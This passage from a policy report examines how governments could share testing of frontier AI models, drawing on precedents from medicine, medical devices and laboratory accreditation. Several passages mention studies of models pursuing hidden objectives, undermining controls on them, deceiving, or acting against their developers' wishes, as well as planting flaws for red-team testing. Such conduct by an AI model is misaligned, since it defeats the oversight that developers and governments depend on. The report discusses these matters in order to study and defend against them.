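The audit replaces only some of the checks a manufacturer faces. The American regulator accepts it only in place of routine inspections, so the regulator can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem, and it still inspects work covered by its radiation rules. A device still needs any approval each country requires. Because the EU is only an observer, a manufacturer that sells there needs a separate European assessment.

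Levy and colleagues report that only Canada requires the audit, and that it does so for every class of device except the lowest-risk one. Elsewhere, manufacturers take part because one audit is less trouble than several.

### Medicine factories: two decades to agree

The EU and the United States took 21 years to fully recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, even though both are large, experienced regulators with similar standards. They signed an agreement in 1998 that gave them three years to establish whether their inspections were equivalent, but they did not do so in that time.

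The EU had to assess only one American agency, the FDA, while the FDA had to assess an authority in every member state because each country inspects the factories on its own territory.

A 2012 US law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and in May 2014 the FDA and the EU resumed work on recognising each other's inspections. FDA staff observed the audits that EU countries already carried out on each other's inspectorates, and studied each country's laws, inspection reports and conflict-of-interest rules. The European Commission finished its assessment of the FDA in June 2017. When the revised agreement took effect that November, the FDA had recognised eight of the 28 national authorities. It recognised the last of the 28, Slovakia's, in July 2019.

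The EU and the United States now normally use each other's reports on medicine factories in the other's territory, which frees inspectors for countries where neither has a trusted partner. EU importers no longer have to retest every batch of medicine that an American factory has tested. Either side may still inspect a factory itself if it sees a reason to. The agreement began with the easier products, leaving out human blood, tissues and organs and postponing a decision on vaccines.

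The second attempt went better partly because the FDA could build on audits that already existed and recognise the authorities one at a time. The Network has no such audits to observe. But an AI institute is much smaller than a national inspectorate and has far less history to review.

### How laboratories show that they agree

Other industries check laboratories in two ways. Accreditation examines how a laboratory works, and proficiency testing examines whether it gets the right answer.

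To accredit a laboratory, a national body sends assessors there to check it against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. They look at staff training, equipment, methods, records and how the laboratory calculates the uncertainty in its results. The body accredits the laboratory only for specific tests, so one accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to test for bacteria. National bodies also evaluate each other, and on that basis accept each other's accreditations.

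In proficiency testing, an organiser divides one sample among many laboratories without telling them the answer. Each reports its measurement, and the organiser usually converts it into a score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers reasonable for competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more requires the laboratory to find out what went wrong. If the accepted value for lead in a water sample is 10 micrograms per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 11 gets a *z* of 1 and passes, while one that reports 13.5 gets a *z* of 3.5 and fails.

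Governments could do the same with a downloadable AI model. Suppose ten institutes run the same hacking tasks on it, the accepted success rate is 60% and σ is 4 percentage points. An institute that reports 47% gets a *z* of −3.25 and should look for a fault in its set-up. The Network's joint exercises were similar, but they were meant to improve methods rather than grade the institutes.

The hardest part is establishing the accepted value, because nobody knows a model's true success rate in advance. In a water test, the organiser can add a measured amount of lead to clean water and so knows how much the participants should find. The usual substitute is the average of the participants' results, but that average is wrong if they all make the same mistake, as they would with the faulty Intercode puzzles.

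For red teaming, the organiser could plant a flaw in a model for testers to find. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which had only remote access, as government testers usually do, failed. With four teams and one objective, the experiment was far too small to show how much the access mattered.

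A larger exercise could supply the missing estimate of how often each institute overlooks a danger. If an organiser planted ten weaknesses and an institute found seven, its estimated miss rate would be 30%. With only ten weaknesses, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the organiser would have to plant many more or repeat the exercise. The planted weaknesses would also have to resemble natural ones, or the exercise would measure only how well institutes find artificial flaws.

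### Forty-five agreements or one

Ten governments would need 45 separate agreements among themselves, one for each pair. For *n* governments the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. An eleventh government would add ten more agreements, whereas under a common agreement it would sign the same text as the others.

The number of bilateral agreements that one shared agreement replaces grows quickly with membership. To cover every pair of members, the 45 countries in the OECD's chemicals system would need 990 bilateral agreements, and the 36 in the Common Criteria Arrangement would need 630.

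Checking competence probably takes more work than negotiating the agreements. With separate agreements, each of the ten governments would have to assess the other nine, making 90 assessments. If they appointed joint teams and accepted the teams' findings, they would need only ten. The FDA took 62 months to assess 28 European authorities, an average of about 2.2 months each. At that rate, one government would need about 20 months to assess its nine partners in the Network alone.

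A common agreement also has drawbacks. Its terms have to satisfy the member that trusts the others least, and one weak tester can lower the level that everyone will accept. Changing the agreement requires wide consent. Two close partners can agree on more, and sooner, as Britain and the United States did for AI in 2024.

### What recognition requires

Mutual recognition depends on a stable test method, proof that each tester is competent, and a legal requirement that the accepted result satisfies. AI testing does not yet fully meet any of these conditions.

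The OECD revises its test methods often, but a study of a chemical remains useful for years because the chemical doesn't change. Frontier models change every few months, and tests become too easy as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run of the UK institute's hardest network test, so that test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Governments may therefore have to base recognition on rules for how tests are run, such as rules on records, scoring and repeat runs, and let the test questions change. The OECD's rules on laboratory practice for chemicals similarly apply whichever test a laboratory runs. The Network's July 2026 guidance is a start, but it covers only automated tests.

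Countries also differ in competence. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety, evaluation and verification. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed secret work, and Qiao and colleagues warn against reading it as a ranking. Still, having an AI institute is weak evidence that a country can test a model well. Accreditation and blind proficiency tests would provide better evidence. The Network could begin with models that anyone can download, which wouldn't require asking a developer for access.

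Mutual recognition is useful to companies when laws or buyers require the tests. A pesticide company benefits because every country demands safety studies, and one study can satisfy them all. Canada's rule gives medical device manufacturers a firm reason to have the single audit. In Britain, few buyers or laws required certificates for security products, so the government saw little point in issuing them.

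Most government tests of AI models are voluntary, so recognition would not release a developer from any duty in Britain or the United States. The EU's AI Act, however, obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. If the European Commission agreed to count a British test towards that duty, the developer might not need a second one. Elsewhere, recognition would save a developer work only if governments that accepted another's result also stopped asking for their own access to the model.

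## Proposals for sharing the testing of AI models

Researchers, a testing company and two governments have each suggested ways to share the testing of frontier models. Most proposals were made before the American export ban and the dispute over Mythos 5.1, so they assume more cooperation from Washington than other governments can now count on.

### Sharing among governments

#### Ranks within the Network

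*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed dividing the Network's members into three ranks. Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shortly before the Network first met in November 2024. Core members would be countries with well-resourced institutes and strong cybersecurity. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything members share. Associate members would be countries with newer efforts, and they would see some of this information but have no vote. Companies, universities and international bodies could join as observers on particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and a few that rotate among other core members.

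Under the proposal, members would share some of their test results, partly so that governments without access to a model could still learn about its risks. Adan and colleagues expected resistance from companies, which might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements with an institute that passes on its results, and from governments, which might withhold anything related to national security.

The ranks depend on a country's resources and commitment, neither of which shows whether its test results are correct. The Common Criteria arrangement for security products more usefully divides members into those that issue certificates and those that only accept them. A permanent seat would also have put the United States at the centre of the group without obliging it to share anything.

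#### Dividing work between Britain and the EU

Thurnherr, who sorted institutes' information into tiers, also worked with Uuk and others on *Looking Ahead* (2025), a plan for the UK institute and the EU's AI Office. It distinguishes four levels of joint work. The two bodies could solve a problem together, adapt their separate work so that it fits together, keep each other informed, or stay apart.

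The brief proposes that the EU's AI Office and its British counterpart jointly test models already on the market, agree on who evaluates which systems, and recognise each other's results. Britain might lead on new test methods and frontier abilities, while the AI Office worked on standard procedures and building up private evaluators. The brief singles out Britain's tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers as useful to the AI Office and to developers that have to show compliance with EU law. It suggests starting with a memorandum between the two bodies.

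Pre-release tests that involve national security or sensitive access would stay separate, because a leak is more likely when more people have access. These tests put the most pressure on a developer's staff, so the plan would save little work in the weeks before a launch. The two bodies also have different powers. The AI Office can investigate and punish a company, so a developer that volunteers a model to the British body may not want the results to reach a regulator.

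#### One subject per institute

Institutes could also avoid repeating each other's work by specialising. Belfield gives the example of one institute studying the internal workings of models while another measures how much those models help people with biology. Each could then go deeper than if it spread a small budget over every danger. Belfield argues that if the institutes agreed on the steps for testing one danger and built those steps into their countries' rules, they would in effect have created an international standard.

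If each institute specialises in a different subject, no second institute checks its results. On the earlier illustrative figures, a lone specialist in biology would have to miss fewer than 26% of biological dangers to do better than two general testers with similar methods, and fewer than 9% to do better than two independent ones. Specialisation therefore makes most sense where institutes already work in similar ways. Another risk is that the only specialist in a subject stops sharing, as the US centre might.

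#### An international consortium

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose that a consortium of developers and independent evaluators, rather than a model's own developer, choose who tests it. They worry that developers who choose their own evaluators will come to favour lenient ones. The consortium would assign each part of a test to an evaluator it had accredited for that kind of risk. Each evaluator would then report and recommend approving or rejecting the model.

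The consortium would deliberately keep some duplication, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues call diversity and redundancy the best available protection while the science is immature. They would save effort by reserving continuous red teaming for the newest and largest models and using established tests for models of a size that evaluators already understand. If an evaluator found an unexpected danger, the consortium would quickly warn other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers warn each other about unpatched software flaws.

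Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to the arrangements that work in other industries, because it has accredited testers, more than one opinion and a neutral body to assign the work. It also needs the most power, because a developer could ignore an assignment it disliked unless a law or a large customer required the consortium's tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that hiding evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators would not fear losing future work, may be unrealistic in such a small field.

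#### Test once, share if the developer wishes

Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and tests models, announced a partnership with the US centre, then still an institute. The two would develop tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer could test a model once and, "if desired", share the results with the institutes in the Network. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

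The offer lets the developer share good results and withhold bad ones. The tests Scale named cover mathematics, reasoning and AI coding, not the weapons and hacking capabilities that governments most want to test. Scale was also selling a service. In June 2025 Meta, itself an AI developer, agreed to buy 49% of Scale, so a government would have good reason to want a second opinion on Scale's tests of a Meta model.

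#### Britain and Canada

The most recent agreement between two members of the Network, the UK and Canada, came on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request to withhold models from the British. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will regularly exchange information on frontier abilities, risks and test methods, and will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate.

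Their only promise on testing itself is to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" and staff exchanges. They also plan compatible standards that would make it easier to recognise good security practices, but this falls well short of recognising each other's test results. The announcement does not mention access to unreleased models.

Britain and Canada would be good partners for a trial in which each separately tests the same downloadable model and they then compare results. They already exchange secret intelligence, and they would need nothing from a developer or the White House.

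#### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who assigns the tests | Must testers pass on findings? | Who checks the testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks in the Network | Each government | No | Nobody, beyond the entry criteria |
| EU and Britain | The two bodies, by agreement | Only if a memorandum requires it | Each body checks itself |
| One subject per institute | The institutes | Expected, but not required | Not specified |
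| Consortium | The consortium | Yes, with a recommendation | The consortium |
| Scale AI | The developer | No, the developer decides | Not specified |
| Britain and Canada | Each government | Not specified | Not specified |

### Private evaluators inside the developers

In autumn 2026 private evaluators began to get a kind of access that governments rarely have. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that it can show the material to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

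According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and the company cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the terms of access and publication matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information,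 but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed with four assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named on 16 November. Each has its own subject:

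- Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
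- Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's terms are stricter than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested when he promised "employee-like access" in September. Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), says it can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that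 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

#### Could several governments accept one private report?

Governments can already use a published third-party report as evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR published the report, so the governments of Kenya and the United States can read the same findings. No developer had to host teams from ten governments to produce it.

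But the report covers different dangers from those most government institutes test for. It assesses whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A government that wants to know whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into the country's power grid would need another test.

In some ways that makes private reports more useful to governments, because they fill a gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier, when the developer is using the model internally. It cites the security incident involving Hugging Face, which arose well before any final version existed, so more tests just before launch would not have caught it.

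The nearest precedent is the single audit of medical device factories, which also examines the company more than the product. But regulators vet those auditors, and no government appears to do the same for METR or Apollo. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties would usually have to step aside.

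This objection would be decisive if governments treated a METR report as a licence, but it matters less if they treat it as one piece of evidence. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold also counts in its favour. Relying on one assessor is a separate problem. METR has assessed four of the main developers and now has staff inside one and an agreement with another, so a mistake in its methods could affect reports on all of them.

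A break-in could also expose confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

### What the law allows

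The EU's AI Act is the most open to shared testing. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, but does not specify who must run the tests. Under the code of practice, developers who sign it should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable.

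The code requires an outside evaluator to have expertise in the danger concerned, good information security and an agreement to protect confidential material. It does not require the evaluator to be European, so a developer could plausibly offer a test by the UK institute as its outside evaluation. The Commission would judge whether the test was good enough. Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

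Article 39 of the Act lets an assessment body in another country do the work of an EU-approved one if the EU has an agreement with that country. But the article concerns "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, and does not cover tests of frontier models as such.

California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. If the office designates a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, developers can follow that instead. This is the only requirement for which the law accepts compliance with federal rules. The law also requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. Testing by a foreign government does not excuse a developer from any of the law's duties.

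In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model. As introduced, the bill does not appear to let foreign test results count towards that requirement. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors could add a clause accepting foreign results if they reintroduce it.

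Anthropic says that developers who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence voluntarily pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This may lead to more reports, but a government would still need its own reason to trust them.

### Objections and replies

Most government tests of AI end in advice rather than an approval that another government could recognise. Canada could still promise to stop asking for its own access to a model when a British report meets agreed conditions. The developer would then have a reason to let the British pass on the details.

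Test methods also change faster than governments can negotiate. The Common Criteria reform took five years, and the UK institute's hardest hacking test was useful only until a model passed it every time. An agreement would go out of date if it named particular tests. It could last much longer if it specified who tests, what records they keep, who receives those records and how quickly, and let the testers revise their methods.

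The speed of releases is a harder problem. On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 by then, and it released Fable 5.2 four days later. Governments can attach a result to a named version and agree in advance on what requires a new test. A small update might need only a rerun of a fixed set of tasks. But if a model succeeds at about 60% of 200 tasks, chance alone could move its score by almost ten points between two runs, so the rerun might miss a smaller real improvement.

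A lead tester in the developer's home country may be lenient or withhold its findings from the governments that rely on it. A second tester from another country reduces both risks if it has its own access and its own right to report. It cannot help if the home government forbids the developer to give foreigners access, as the United States did in June. Nobody has proposed an arrangement that would work under such a ban. The other governments would have to wait until the product went on sale in their own countries.

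Finally, a country that only reads other people's reports may lose the ability to judge their quality. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the EU and Britain jointly pay researchers to move between their offices, and Britain and Canada are considering similar exchanges. Qiao and colleagues want test tools, standard methods and case studies to be available to more countries. Teams can also practise on models that anyone can download.

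None of this fully replaces experience of attacking an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Institutes would get that experience if they took turns as the second tester of new models. If five developers launched 26 models a year between them and four qualified institutes shared the role, each institute would test six or seven.

### One launch, worked through

Suppose an American developer is about to launch a new model, and all ten members of the Network want to know whether it is dangerous. In a design that borrows its parts from other industries, two institutes test the model fully, one of them from outside the United States. For this launch, they are the US centre and the UK institute. The other eight members read a shared report and ask questions, and a government with secret questions can reserve a short test of its own.

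Before any launch, the developer signs one contract with all ten governments. The contract specifies what each government will receive, so that nobody can withhold bad results later. Every three months, the two testers circulate a general test plan, and the other eight governments can propose changes, such as more attempts at each hacking task or prompts in Kiswahili. Because the plan is not tied to a particular model, sharing it does not reveal anything about a launch.

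| Working days | The two full testers | The developer | The other eight governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Test separately, without comparing notes | Supplies the ordinary and reduced-safeguard versions, and hears of serious flaws at once | Receive nothing yet |
| 11–12 | Compare findings, confirm each other's and write one report | Checks the report for trade secrets | Receive nothing yet |
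| 13–15 | Answer questions and rerun disputed tests | Answers one combined list of questions | Two named officials in each read the report and send up to three questions |
| 16–18 | Retest the repaired version | Supplies the version it plans to launch | Up to two governments run reserved tests of two days each |
| 19–20 | Add the last results and any disagreement | Decides whether to launch | Receive the final report |
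| After launch | Publish a summary | Gives notice of updates | Receive detailed records, without dangerous prompts |

On the first day, the developer briefs both teams together and gives them any recent report by an evaluator working inside the company, which should spare the developer's staff some of the long questionnaires. The teams then stop talking to each other until day 11, because the overlap between their lists of findings is useful only if they searched separately.

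The report that the eight governments see on day 13 states which version the teams tested, with which safeguards, for how long and with how many attempts. It describes each serious weakness without giving the prompt that exploits it, and notes where the two teams disagree. Kenya's officials might notice that neither team tried fraud messages in Kiswahili and ask for a test that afternoon. After the launch, they could read the model's answers themselves and warn Kenyan banks if necessary.

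Reserved tests are for work that a government cannot hand to someone else. France, for example, has nuclear weapons and might have test questions about them that it would not show even to the British. It would run those tests itself, perhaps in a secure room, and tell the developer what to repair. It would tell the other governments, in one sentence, whether it had found a serious problem. Tests that need only a language or a legal judgement would go through the two full testers.

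The European Commission would keep its legal power to run its own evaluation. But it could appoint some of the UK institute's specialists as its independent experts, if they were willing and met its criteria. The same two weeks of work might then also serve a legal purpose in the EU.

The developer's load can be counted in tester-days, meaning one team with access for one working day. The two full testers need 18 each and the reserved tests take four in total, which makes 40. If all ten governments tested the model for two weeks each, the total would be 100. The design is much less demanding than that, but about four times as demanding as giving the British and the Americans a working week each, as developers have often done. A developer would have reason to accept it only if the alternative were ten separate requests.

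The proposal's weakest point is that it sends the report to eight more governments before launch. If each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 8%. A developer that found this risk too high could insist on sending the report on launch day. The eight governments would still learn what the testers found, but their questions would come too late to change the product.

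The process takes four weeks, which is within the 30 days that the June order allows for the American government's preview. A British team could therefore work alongside the Americans without delaying the launch, if the White House let it start on the first day. If the White House refused, the British would start after the Americans finished, and the other eight governments would wait for a report that no American law requires anyone to send them.
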